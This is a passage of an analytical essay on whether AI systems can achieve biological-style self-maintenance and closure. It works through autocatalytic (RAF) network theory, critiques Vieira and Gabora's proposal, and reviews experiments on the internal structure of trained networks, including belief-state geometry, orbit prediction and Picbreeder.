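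This reply saves the premise but weakens the argument against outside objectives. If origins don't matter for organisms, it should not count against a network that an engineer chose its loss or starting weights. The network should instead be judged by whether it still needs people to keep it going. A language model with fixed weights no longer needs its loss or optimiser, but it does need electricity, working chips and a stored copy of its weights. Its main problem is therefore its reliance on outside upkeep rather than the source of its objective.

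It also follows that an outside process could in principle produce a self-sustaining system, but natural selection is only a partial precedent for this. Bich notes that organisational theorists criticised evolutionary biology for taking for granted organisms that could already maintain themselves and reproduce. Gradient descent starts with a network that can do neither, and the network can reach a low loss without maintaining itself.

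### A robot that replaces its own parts

In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel challenges the assumption that an AI system's parts must always come from outside. He imagines a solar-powered robot that moves towards light when its battery is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if it loses power. When part of its leg fails, the robot orders a replacement, scans it for compatibility, and installs it. It has three processors, so two can keep it running while it replaces the third. Sensors inside its plastic shell detect light coming through cracks.

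Schwitzgebel considers two objections. The first is that the robot doesn't make its own parts. He answers that humans also need vitamins and amino acids that they can't make, and that the robot could assemble a leg from three pieces. The second is that the robot replaces parts only occasionally, while a cell replaces its parts all the time. He doubts that this matters, but suggests that the robot could live somewhere acidic and constantly release lacquer to restore its shell.

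The comparison with food is weaker than it seems. People break down the protein they eat into amino acids, which their ribosomes assemble into new proteins, whereas the robot receives finished processors. It would be more like a person if it made its own circuits from raw silicon. Joining three pieces of a leg is a small step in that direction.

The robot seems to be a borderline case under Montévil and Mossio's definition. The processors control the arm that replaces them, and they can also direct repairs to the arm, so each helps keep the other in place. But a processor can direct computation only because of its circuits, which were made in a factory. Whether the robot has closure depends on whether installing a part counts as producing the features that let the part do its job. Mossio and Bich consider closure outside biology highly unlikely, but Schwitzgebel's robot suggests at least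 a partial version would be possible.

Schwitzgebel's robot is much weaker evidence about training, because engineers give it the ability to detect and replace broken parts. The example suggests that people could build a self-maintaining AI system, but not that rewarding a network or reducing its prediction errors would make it self-maintaining.

A model might also support itself by earning money, if customers pay for its answers and its owner spends the income on electricity and new chips. Montévil and Mossio discuss a similar case, in which some members of a group hunt and others cook. The members depend on each other, but hunting maintains their bodies only through later steps, so the dependence is indirect and the group is not strictly closed. By the same reasoning, the model and its owner would not be strictly closed either. Under a looser definition, the closed system would be the whole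 company, including its staff, and the model would be only one part.

### Hardware, software and behaviour

These examples treat an AI system as a physical object. Schwitzgebel suggests that one could instead treat the pattern of electrical activity in a desktop computer as the system and the hardware as its environment. The hardware would then supply the conditions in which the pattern exists, much as a pond does for a bacterium.

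Closure allows for outside support of this kind, but the pattern would still have to produce its own constraints. Ordinary computer memory does not meet this condition. The charge that stores each bit leaks away, so a circuit has to restore it many times a second. The stored pattern lasts only because of this continual work, but the pattern did not build the circuit and does not repair it.

A program could come closer if its parts rebuilt one another inside a simulated world. Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate autopoiesis and that researchers have long been able to create self-producing patterns in simple simulated worlds, but argues that any such simulation must leave out some of what an organism can do. In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that no algorithm can fully describe how a living thing produces the conditions for its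 own existence, although computers can simulate particular aspects of this process. They present this as an interpretation, not a proof.

The disagreement is partly about which system has to maintain itself. A computer running a simulated cell does not maintain itself, because technicians still have to repair its chips. But if the system is the simulated cell, with the computer as its surroundings, then its parts may depend on one another in the right way. Montévil and Mossio define closure in terms of physical processes, which favours treating the computer as the system. Maturana and Varela, in a passage that Schwitzgebel quotes, hold that a system's organisation does not determine what its components are made of, which seems to allow the simulated cell to be the system.

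Kiverstein and colleagues explain that robots that produce their own bodies have proved difficult to build, so some robotics researchers aim instead for patterns of sensing and acting that sustain themselves. A habit is one example. Taking the same route to work each day strengthens the habit, which makes a person more likely to take that route again. An AI agent might develop habits like this without making any of its hardware, but only the pattern of behaviour would be self-maintaining, not the machine that produces it.

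### Whether training stays within a fixed frame

By adjusting weights, training can change which parts of a network interact. If it reduces the weight between two units to zero, one stops directly affecting the other. But ordinary training is limited to the connections that the network's design allows, and it does not change the optimiser's rule.

Not all programs have this limit. Jaeger says that programs that can rewrite their own rules can reproduce the circular dynamics of closure, but that the AI methods in use at the time did not work this way. The premise therefore holds for ordinary training but not for every program a computer could run.

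In *A Tale of Two Principles*, Guénin--Carlut (2026) uses a similar distinction to reconcile the free energy principle with closure of constraints. Any description of a system leaves things out. For example, a pendulum follows a simple law of motion until friction wears through its string. A physicist then needs a new description that includes the string's condition. Organisms keep changing the conditions that determine how they behave, so a description with fixed variables eventually stops working.

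Guénin--Carlut therefore uses two versions of the principle for different purposes. Friston's classical version describes what a system does while its constraints stay the same. A relational version, based on work by Chris Fields, Friston and others that borrows from quantum theory, describes how the system rebuilds its constraints and so changes what it can do. For a bacterium, the classical version might describe how it swims towards food, and the relational version might describe how it builds the machinery it needs to swim and sense food.

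If this works, the two theories are compatible, but much of the critics' argument still holds. Guénin--Carlut accepts that the classical version does not fully describe life, because it leaves out how organisms build themselves. The classical version also fits ordinary training better, since the loss and the network's design stay the same while the weights change. The relational version might describe systems that rebuild their constraints, but that would not show that training a network to reduce prediction error makes it rebuild its own.

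### Testing a claim of closure

Closure is difficult to test because the same thing can be a constraint over one period and part of a process over another. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* avoids this problem by examining closure of processes instead, but candles and tornadoes also have this kind of closure. Bich also cites critics who doubt that there is a single correct way to identify constraints in practice.

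*A Matter of Time* argues that a diagram of mutually dependent parts cannot show that a real system has closure. Investigators also need evidence about the system's materials, its timing and its response to intervention. The paper counts a system as autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that make it up while remaining open to matter from outside. It rejects stability alone as a test of agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable.

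The simplest test of a supposed constraint is to change it and see whether the process changes. A language model's weights would pass this test, since changing them changes its answers. A harder test is whether the system can regenerate the constraint. A cell can start making an enzyme again after a block on its production is lifted, but a deployed model does not restore deleted weights, so an engineer has to reload a saved copy.

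Another test is how far a system controls what it takes from its surroundings. A bacterium makes the proteins that carry the sugar it needs through its membrane, whereas a language model's operators control the electricity it needs. Schwitzgebel's robot would have more control than the model, because it looks for light and rejects unsuitable parts.

A system with spare capacity can keep working after damage without repairing itself. For example, a network may still give good answers after someone removes some of its weights, because the remaining weights are enough to do the job. To test for self-repair, an investigator would have to check whether the network restores the missing weights, or develops others that do the same work, without outside help.

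## Autocatalytic networks as an alternative to prediction and reward

The theory of autocatalytic networks, which comes from research on the origin of life, is easier to test than closure of constraints. It defines a group of reactions that makes its own catalysts, and it includes a fast algorithm for finding such groups. Vieira and Gabora apply this theory to AI. They think a coherent world model forms when a system's representations help to produce one another, and they want developers to aim for this directly.

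### Reactions that make their own catalysts

A catalyst, such as an enzyme, speeds up a reaction without being used up. Cells need catalysts for most of their reactions, including the ones that make the catalysts. In the 1970s and 1980s, Stuart Kauffman suggested how such a system could start without any molecule having to copy itself. If a mixture contains enough kinds of molecule, some group of them will probably catalyse one another's formation from simple ingredients.

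The mathematicians Mike Steel and Wim Hordijk developed this idea into RAF theory. The letters stand for "reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated". The theory starts with a list of possible reactions, a list of which molecules catalyse which reactions, and a food set, which contains the molecules that the surroundings supply. A RAF set is a group of reactions that meets two conditions:

1. Every reaction has at least one catalyst that is in the food set or that the group produces.
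2. The group can build all of its ingredients from the food set using only its own reactions.

Chemists have built such sets in the laboratory, including one with nine peptides (short chains of amino acids) and one with 16 RNA molecules. Hordijk and Steel (2018) write in *Autocatalytic Networks at the Basis of Life's Origin and Organization* that almost the entire metabolic network of the bacterium *E. coli* also forms one. They consider autocatalytic sets necessary but not sufficient for life-like behaviour.

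### A worked example

Suppose the food set contains *a* and *b*, and three reactions are possible:

| Reaction | Ingredients | Product | Catalyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* and *b* | *c* | *d* |
| 2 | *a* and *c* | *d* | *c* |
| 3 | *b* and *d* | *e* | *g* |

*Minimal autocatalytic networks* (Steel, Hordijk and Smith, 2012) describes an algorithm that finds the largest RAF set by removing reactions that cannot belong to one. It first lists everything the food could produce if reactions didn't need catalysts. Here *a* and *b* give *c*, then *d*, then *e*. The algorithm then deletes any reaction that has an ingredient missing from the list or no catalyst on it. It deletes reaction 3 because nothing makes *g*, so *g* is not on the list.

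The algorithm repeats these steps with the remaining reactions. The list is now *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, which is everything that reactions 1 and 2 need, so the algorithm stops. These two reactions are the largest RAF set and also the only one, because reaction 1 needs the *d* that reaction 2 makes, and reaction 2 needs the *c* that reaction 1 makes. If the food also included *g*, reaction 3 would join the set.

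When only *a* and *b* are present, the loop can start only if reaction 1 first happens slowly without its catalyst. Strictly, it has to happen twice, because reaction 2 uses up one molecule of *c* and needs another as its catalyst, but the RAF conditions do not depend on the number of molecules. *Random biochemical networks* (Mossel and Steel, 2004) defines a stricter kind of set, called a CAF, in which every catalyst must already be present when a reaction first needs it. The example is a RAF set but not a CAF.

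A RAF set is not necessarily self-maintaining either. *Long-term behaviours of Autocatalytic sets* (Ravoni, 2020) explains that the two conditions do not determine how a network behaves over time or guarantee that it is stable. If *d* breaks down before it has helped make enough *c* to replace itself, the loop dies out, even though reactions 1 and 2 still meet both conditions.

The conditions are also looser than closure of constraints, because the food can supply all the catalysts. *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets* (Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman, 2012) gives an example of a RAF set with a single reaction, whose ingredients and catalyst are all food. No part of that set depends on any other part. This becomes important when researchers apply the theory to neural networks.

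### When RAF sets appear

Kauffman expected autocatalytic sets to appear abruptly as a chemistry became more varied. Researchers usually study this with a model in which molecules are strings of 0s and 1s. Reactions join two strings or cut one in two, the shortest strings are food, and catalysts are assigned to reactions at random. If strings can have up to 10 digits, there are 2,046 molecules and 16,388 reactions, or about 8 reactions per molecule. With up to 20 digits, there are about 18 per molecule. Raising the maximum length therefore adds ways to make each molecule, so a catalysed route to it becomes more likely.

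Mossel and Steel proved that RAF sets become likely once the number of reactions each molecule catalyses grows in proportion to the maximum molecule length. In simulations with strings of up to 20 digits, one to two reactions per molecule were enough. CAFs need far more catalysis. By Mossel and Steel's formula, a chemistry with strings of up to 20 digits has at most a 10% chance of containing a CAF unless some molecules catalyse about 8,700 reactions or more.

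Steel and colleagues simulated 1,000 random chemistries at each level of catalysis, with strings of up to 10 digits as molecules. They found no RAF sets when each molecule catalysed fewer than 1.2 reactions on average. Just above that level, 6 of the 1,000 chemistries had an RAF set, and these sets contained 1,222 reactions on average. They also proved that small RAF sets are unlikely at the threshold, so RAF sets tend to be large when they first appear.

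However, 1,222 reactions is only about 7% of the total. The share could not be much higher, because only about 14% of reactions have any catalyst at that level of catalysis. Hordijk and colleagues measured the largest RAF sets in chemistries that had about a 50% chance of containing one. These sets made up about 15% of all reactions when the strings were short and about 6% when they had up to 16 digits.

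### From molecules to thoughts

RAF theory does not require reactions to be chemical. In *Tractable Models of Self-Sustaining Autocatalytic Networks*, Steel and Hordijk (2018) say that a "reaction" can be any process that turns items into new items with the help of similar items that it does not use up.

Gabora and Steel (2017), in *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture*, use this freedom to model how early humans became able to follow a train of thought. The molecules are mental representations such as memories and concepts. A reaction changes what someone is thinking about, and the catalyst is whatever prompts the change. In one of their examples, someone thinking about a dog considers their mother's point of view, which acts as the catalyst, and forms a new opinion of the dog.

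Gabora and Steel (2020), in *Modeling a Cognitive Transition at the Origin of Cultural Evolution*, propose that only events in the outside world could prompt new thoughts in the earliest human minds. In their account, larger brains later stored memories in more detail, so memories shared more features and could prompt one another. Past a certain threshold, trains of thought became long and frequent. They connect this change to the hand axe, which appeared about 1.76 million years ago. Making a simple stone flake took only repeated blows, but making a hand axe required combining the ideas of edging, thinning and shaping.

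The analogy has two weaknesses. A chemical catalyst comes out of a reaction unchanged, but Gabora and Steel accept that a mental one may not. If someone remembers a rock denting wood, their idea of the rock may change too, since they now know that it can dent wood. The other weakness is that the model contains a RAF set whether or not the mind has crossed the threshold. Gabora and Steel define the set as all the changes of thought that have actually occurred, and in their model each of these had a catalyst. Minds on either side of the threshold therefore differ in how long their trains of thought are. Finding a RAF set in a mind or an AI system would, on its own, be little evidence of how well its ideas fit together.

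### Vieira and Gabora's proposal

Vieira and Gabora extend the analogy to AI. They say a system has "constraint closure" if it contains a RAF set of representations, and they suggest that large-scale, lasting closure may be necessary for machine consciousness.

| RAF theory | Chemistry | Vieira and Gabora's version | One step of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element | Molecule | Representation | A token's list of numbers |
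| Reaction | Joining or splitting molecules | Mental operation, such as an analogy | Mixing information from several tokens |
| Catalyst | Molecule that speeds up the reaction | Stimulus or thought that triggers the operation | Query |
| Food set | Molecules from the surroundings | Data, prompts and prior knowledge | Tokens in the prompt |

The query in the last column is one of three lists of numbers that a transformer computes from each token, along with the key and the value. Attention compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on to produce relevance scores. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 (scores of 2 and 0 become 0.88 and 0.12) and uses these weights to mix the values. Vieira and Gabora treat the values as ingredients, the query as the catalyst and the updated token as the product. Since earlier steps produced the query, they say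 the network makes its own catalysts.

Vieira and Gabora describe in-context learning as a short-lived RAF set. In the prompt "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:", the word pairs would be food, and the repeated format would act as a catalyst for translation. The operations involved would then support one another until the prompt changed and the set dissolved. Researchers have traced some in-context learning to particular attention heads (separate copies of the attention operation), so they could test this idea by checking whether those heads depend on one another in a loop. Vieira and Gabora do not run such a test.

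They also propose that abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow come from crossing a RAF threshold. Their theorem assumes that each element has the same independent chance of catalysing each operation. That is a reasonable starting point for an unknown chemistry, but training sets a network's connections together to reduce a loss. The theorem also assumes that the operations behind a particular ability belong to a RAF set, and does not show that the ability needs one.

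A more serious problem is that the proof uses a procedure that can miss RAF sets. The procedure starts from the food and repeatedly adds reactions whose ingredients and catalysts are already present, and the proof wrongly treats the result as containing every RAF set. In the worked example, none of the three reactions has its catalyst when only *a* and *b* are present, so the procedure stops immediately and misses the RAF set formed by reactions 1 and 2. Mossel and Steel had used the same procedure to find CAFs, which need far more catalysis. The learning algorithm that Vieira and Gabora propose has the same flaw, because it adds an operation only if its catalyst is already available.

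### Are prediction and closure different objectives?

Vieira and Gabora's central mathematical claim is that reducing prediction error does not necessarily increase closure, or the other way round. They write the closure objective as

L = f(Integration, Autocatalysis, Coherence)

Integration is the size of the largest RAF set, autocatalysis is how much the representations catalyse one another's production, and coherence is how consistent the representations are. But the function *f* is never specified, so nobody can calculate a network's score or train a network to improve it.

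One measure of coherence they suggest is "internal surprisal", which is how surprising a representation is given the system's other representations. This is a kind of prediction error, but for something inside the system. The nodes in Spisak and Friston's network already learn from such errors, since each one predicts its own state from the states of the others. On this measure, prediction and closure differ mostly in whether the system predicts the outside world or other parts of itself.

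For the prediction objective, Vieira and Gabora state that

−E[ln p_θ(x)] = E[D(p(z|x) ‖ p_θ(z|x))]

Here *x* is what the system observes, *z* is the hidden cause, *p* is the true distribution and p_θ is the model's. The left side is the average log-loss, and the right side is the average gap between the correct belief about the hidden cause and the model's belief.

These quantities are not equal. Suppose a hidden switch is on half the time, and a lamp is lit exactly when the switch is on. An accurate model of this gives a lit lamp a probability of 0.5, so its log-loss is 0.69. It always infers the switch's state correctly, so the gap is 0. A second model wrongly gives the lamp a 10% chance of being lit when the switch is on and a 90% chance when it is off. It also gives a lit lamp a probability of 0.5, so its log-loss is again 0.69, but the gap is 2.30. Variational free energy is the sum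 of a surprisal and a gap like these, whereas Vieira and Gabora's equation sets the two equal.

This mistake does not refute their claim, which they could state using the log-loss alone. Their proof has two cases. The first is a network that memorises its training data like a lookup table, which they say has low prediction error and little closure. The second is a rigid system with strong internal connections and false expectations, which they say has high closure and high prediction error. They do not specify either system, calculate its loss or find its largest RAF set. They also say that L is low in the first case because closure is weak, and at its minimum in the second because closure is strong.

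The lookup table may not even have low closure. Suppose each entry turns an input into an answer, and the prompt triggers the lookup. The inputs and the prompt are all food, so every lookup meets both RAF conditions. A table with a million entries would then contain a RAF set of a million reactions, even though no entry affects any other.

A simpler argument supports their conclusion. Two networks can make the same predictions with different internal connections, so they can have the same log-loss but different internal organisation. Low prediction error therefore does not guarantee closure. Whether training tends to produce networks with closure is still an empirical question.

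### The toy experiments

Vieira and Gabora present three small experiments as illustrations of the theory.

| Experiment | Set-up | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction network | 20 elements, 50 possible reactions, 3 food elements | Size of the largest RAF set | Fewer than 5 reactions when the chance of catalysis was below about 0.12; most reactions above about 0.15 |
| Random graph | 100 nodes, with 100 graphs for each chance of a link | Share of nodes in the largest connected group | A large group appeared when the chance of a link was about 0.01 |
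| Small transformer | 2 layers, 4 attention heads, 10-token sequences from a vocabulary of 50 | How widely attention was spread | Attention became more focused during training |

The reaction network is the only one of these with anything like a food set and catalysts. But Vieira and Gabora report starting with the food and repeatedly applying reactions whose catalysts were available. As described, this procedure would miss loops like the one in the worked example. At the transition, each element catalysed about 6.5 reactions on average, compared with one or two in the simulations with strings. Missing such loops would raise the threshold, although the two models also differ in other ways.

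The links in the random graph stand for mutual constraint, and the graph has no reactions, ingredients or catalysts. Mathematicians have known since around 1960 that a large connected group appears in such graphs when each node has about one link on average. With 100 nodes, that means a 1% chance of a link between any two nodes, so the experiment reproduces a known result about graphs.

Connected groups of molecules also arise much more easily than RAF sets. Filisetti, Villani and colleagues (2015), in *On RAF sets and autocatalytic cycles in random reaction networks*, looked for groups in which catalysis leads from every member to every other. When food molecules could not act as catalysts, such groups were common at between 1 and 2.5 catalysed reactions per molecule, but RAF sets were largely absent. The groups had catalysts but could not build all of their ingredients from the food. In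 the worked example, a graph of catalysts and products would likewise connect *g* and *e*, even though reaction 3 can never have its catalyst.

In the transformer experiment, Vieira and Gabora measured attention entropy, which is high when attention is spread widely and low when it is focused. The entropy is 2.30 if a token attends equally to 10 tokens, 0.69 if it attends equally to two, and 0 if it attends to only one. Entropy fell during training, which they interpret as the formation of a RAF set. But entropy would also be 0 in a network where every token attended only to the first one, and those tokens would hardly affect one another. The fall shows that training made attention more selective, but Vieira and Gabora did not check whether the representations formed a RAF set.

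### Would an untrained network qualify?

A good test of closure should distinguish a trained network from one with random weights. Vieira and Gabora's definition does not seem to do this. In an untrained transformer, the first layer computes its values and queries from the prompt, and each later layer computes them from the previous layer's output. Every operation therefore has its ingredients and its catalyst, all of which trace back to the food set, so the whole computation meets the definition of a RAF set before any training. It is even a CAF, because each query exists before the attention step that uses it.

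This is possible because a RAF set does not have to contain a loop if food can act as a catalyst, as Filisetti and colleagues point out. Every transformer then meets the definition. We could stop food from acting as a catalyst, but a RAF set must then contain a loop of catalysis, as Steel and colleagues note. Information in a transformer passes only from earlier layers to later ones while the model computes a token, so no single pass would contain a RAF set, even after training.

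A loop could still form when a model writes text, because each token it produces becomes input. Investigators might also count a query as a catalyst only if removing it would significantly change the result. Training could then affect which queries count, but investigators would have to choose how large a change to require and then run the algorithm on the remaining operations. Attention depends on keys as well as queries, so the extension in *Self-generating autocatalytic networks* (Huson, Xavier and Steel, 2024), which covers reactions that need several catalysts at once, might fit better. Vieira and Gabora leave the search for RAF sets in real AI models to future work.

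### Persistence as the remaining disagreement

Although Vieira and Gabora present closure as an alternative to prediction, they also argue that one kind of prediction leads towards it. In masked-word prediction, training hides some of the words in a text and the model has to fill them in. For example, in "the cup fell off the table", the words "cup" and "table" each help to predict the other when it is hidden. Vieira and Gabora say that this training makes the representations of words depend on one another and drives the system towards closure.

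Masked-word prediction is an outside objective, so Vieira and Gabora accept that such an objective can build mutual constraint. They object mainly that the resulting organisation does not last, because the RAF set behind in-context learning supposedly disappears when the prompt changes.

For Vieira and Gabora, a system that lasts must have "dynamic" closure, meaning that it reorganises itself when new information conflicts with what it already contains. They say that current language models already have "static" closure, because the weights stay fixed after training. But the weights last only because nothing changes them. They consider it an open question whether language models can achieve dynamic closure.

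They suggest building systems that detect their own inconsistencies and generate their own prompts in response. Training a system with its internal agreement as the signal is one way to try this. The signal would come from inside the system, but a designer would still have to decide what counts as an inconsistency.

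## Experiments on networks trained to predict

Vieira and Gabora left the study of real AI models for later, but other researchers have spent years looking inside networks trained to predict. Their experiments are directly relevant to whether training makes a network's parts depend on one another, and to how orderly the resulting structure is.

### Why training ties weights together

The simplest case is again a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, *w*₁ and *w*₂. Suppose their product should be 2. For an input of 1, the error is *e* = 2 − *w*₁*w*₂, and the loss is half the squared error.

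If the steps of gradient descent are infinitely small, the weights change continuously, which researchers call gradient flow. The slope of the loss then gives

rate of change of *w*₁ = *w*₂*e*

rate of change of *w*₂ = *w*₁*e*

The weight *w*₁ changes at the rate *w*₂*e* and *w*₂ changes at the rate *w*₁*e*, so each weight's rate depends on the value of the other. The square of a weight changes at twice the weight times the weight's own rate, which is 2*w*₁*w*₂*e* for both. The difference *w*₁² − *w*₂² therefore stays constant.

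Many pairs of weights multiply to 2, and this rule determines which pair the network reaches. If the weights start at (√3, 0), *w*₁² − *w*₂² starts at 3 and stays there. Substituting *w*₂ = 2/*w*₁ into *w*₁² − *w*₂² = 3 gives *w*₁⁴ − 3*w*₁² − 4 = 0. The only positive solution for *w*₁² is 4, so the weights end at (2, 1). If they start at (0, √3), they end at (1, 2), which gives the same predictions.

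Larger networks have many rules like this. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) describes a five-layer network with 198 weights and 84 conserved quantities. The networks in that paper only multiply and add, but *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves a similar rule for networks whose units output zero when the sum of their weighted inputs is negative. For each hidden unit, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant during training. If all the weights start small, the overall size of the weights therefore stays similar from layer to layer without anyone requiring it.

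Real training takes finite steps, so the rule holds only approximately. With a step size of 0.1, the first step from (√3, 0) raises *w*₂ to about 0.35, and the difference falls from 3 to 2.88.

The two weights constrain each other during training but don't maintain each other afterwards. If someone changes *w*₁ from 2 to 4 in the finished network, the output doubles, and nothing in the network lowers *w*₂ to compensate. If an engineer then restarts training, the output becomes correct again, but the weights settle at about (3.91, 0.51) instead of their original values because the difference between their squares is now 15.

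Gradient descent can also produce order that nobody planned. Wendin and Altafini explain that a deep linear network whose weights start near zero usually learns the strongest pattern in its data first, then the next strongest, and so on. If the weights start large, it learns all the patterns together. This is a simple kind of self-organisation, but it depends on the starting weights, which an engineer chooses.

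### Predictions from above and errors from below

In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the errors in those predictions travel back up. Activity passes through an ordinary network's layers once, but here it keeps changing until the influence of the predictions balances that of the errors.

Take one unit with activity *h*. It predicts that the input below it will be *wh*, while the layer above predicts that *h* itself will be *p*. If the actual input is *x*, the unit's activity changes to reduce

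½(*x* − *wh*)² + ½(*h* − *p*)²

The error below therefore pushes *h* at a rate of *w*(*x* − *wh*), and the prediction from above pulls it back towards *p* at a rate of *h* − *p*. Suppose *x* is 7, *w* is 2, *p* is 1 and *h* starts at 1. With a step size of 0.1, *h* moves to 2, 2.5 and 2.75, and eventually settles at 3.

| Activity *h* | Error below (7 − 2*h*) | Push upwards | Pull downwards | Net rate of change |
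|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In a full network, the layer above is also settling, so a change in any layer can affect the others. Once the activity has settled, the weights change slightly to reduce the remaining errors. Here *w* rises by the learning rate times the error times the activity, which with a learning rate of 0.01 is 0.01 × 1 × 3 = 0.03.

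If something pushes *h* up to 5, it falls back to 3, much as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature. Like a thermostat, the unit can't repair itself. If someone deletes *w*, the unit settles at 1 and the weight stays missing. Learning could regrow the weight, but only by a rule that a designer supplied.

Designers usually build the exchange of predictions and errors into these networks. Ali and colleagues reported in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* (2022) that it can also arise when a network is penalised for using energy. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself at the next step, so it can use past input to predict the next input. If responding to input uses energy, the network can save some by cancelling the input it can predict. For example, if a unit receives an input of 7 at every step, another part of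 the network can send it −7, so that its total input is zero.

In that case, the predictive structure is self-organised, although a designer still chose to penalise energy use. The energy saved also depends on how much is used to make the predictions. According to the survey *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks* (2024), researchers still debate whether predictive coding reduces energy use.

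### Belief states in transformers

Transformers don't have predictive coding built in, but training them to predict the next token can produce detailed internal structure. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this on small transformers in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They generated the training data from simple random processes, so they could calculate what an ideal predictor would need to keep track of.

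One example is a process that outputs a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1 with equal chance), and repeats. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know which of the three comes next. If the observer sees a 0, there is a two-thirds chance that it was the fixed 0 and a one-third chance that it was the random digit. If another 0 follows, the earlier one must have been random, so the next digit must be 1. The observer's probabilities for the three positions are called a belief state.

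Two belief states can give the same prediction for the next digit and still differ. An observer should give 0 and 1 equal chances both before seeing any digits and after seeing "10". But if the next digit is 0, an observer who has now seen "100" can be certain that a 1 will follow, while one who has seen only "0" should give 1 a two-thirds chance. An ideal predictor therefore has to remember information that doesn't affect its next prediction.

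In their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. The ideal belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The transformer represented each token with 64 numbers. The researchers searched this 64-dimensional space for a plane that matched the triangle, and found one that closely reproduced the fractal.

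This method might find a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal appeared gradually during training. A slice fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

They also tried a process with 36 belief states, many of which gave the same next-token prediction. The layers together represented all of these states, though no single layer did. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The match with distances between next-token predictions was much weaker, at 0.31.

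This is good evidence of self-organisation, since the network was never given the hidden states. But the shape of the pattern comes from the process that generated the data, and an ideal predictor with a completely different design would have the same belief states. The experiments used at most five hidden states and three tokens. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformer uses the pattern to update its beliefs, so the result provides little evidence about how its parts constrain one another.

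### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Shai and colleagues used a probe, a simple model that estimates a quantity from a network's activations. A probe can estimate a quantity accurately even if the network doesn't use it. For example, if ice-cream sales always rise and fall with the temperature, a probe could estimate the temperature from the activations of a network that tracks only sales.

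In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked at what a network does when it has to learn something new. They simulated planets orbiting stars under Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of positions. The transformer predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

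The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance. The network's predictions were poor, although a network that had learned this law while predicting orbits should have needed few examples. The researchers used a program to search for formulas that fitted the predictions, and it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was based on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is a mass, and didn't depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

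Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem with the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relies on the board should treat those sequences alike when it learns a new task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for this, while one without that training scored 0.71. The trained transformer was also worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. Yet its top-ranked next move was legal about 90% of the time. They found evidence that such networks group boards by which moves are legal.

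This may be compatible with the belief-state experiments, even though the transformers there kept information that went beyond the next token. Information can be present in a network's activations without guiding how it learns a new task. Shai and colleagues also used much simpler processes, which a small transformer can learn almost perfectly.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a reply to Vafa and colleagues, attributes part of the orbit result to how they represented positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so the transformer had to learn from scratch which intervals were next to each other. According to the reply, this kept it from learning a map of space. With the problem fixed, the transformer still did not arrive at Newton's law, but fitted ellipses to the planets' paths, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton.

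The transformer learned the Newtonian solution only when it was given at most two past positions. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's velocity. A planet that moved from 10 to 12 along a line would reach 14 next without any force, or 13.5 if gravity pulled it back by 0.5. With a longer history, the transformer can fit an ellipse instead.

The reply shows that a transformer can learn Newtonian mechanics by predicting orbits. But which solution the transformer learned depended on how much history the designer chose to show it, which strengthens the case that prediction error alone does not determine a network's internal structure.

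### Fractured and entangled representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce disorganised networks, with what it calls a fractured, entangled representation. A representation is fractured if separate parts of the network do what one part could do, for example if one circuit adds up pencils and another adds up geese. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing a person's hair colour in an image also changes the trees behind them.

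Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. A small neural network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. The website randomly changed the networks behind the chosen pictures to produce the next set. After many generations, one line of pictures led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout as the evolved skull network, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures looked identical. Each unit's activity across all the pixels also forms a picture, so the researchers could see how each network built up its output. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and remained in the later ones, and different units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth.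 The trained network's internal pictures were irregular, and the two sides did not match until the final output.

In the evolved network, changing one weight altered how far the mouth opened, and changing another made the skull wink. Changing a single weight in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. The parts of both networks affect one another, so mutual constraint alone does not guarantee the coherent organisation that Vieira and Gabora want.

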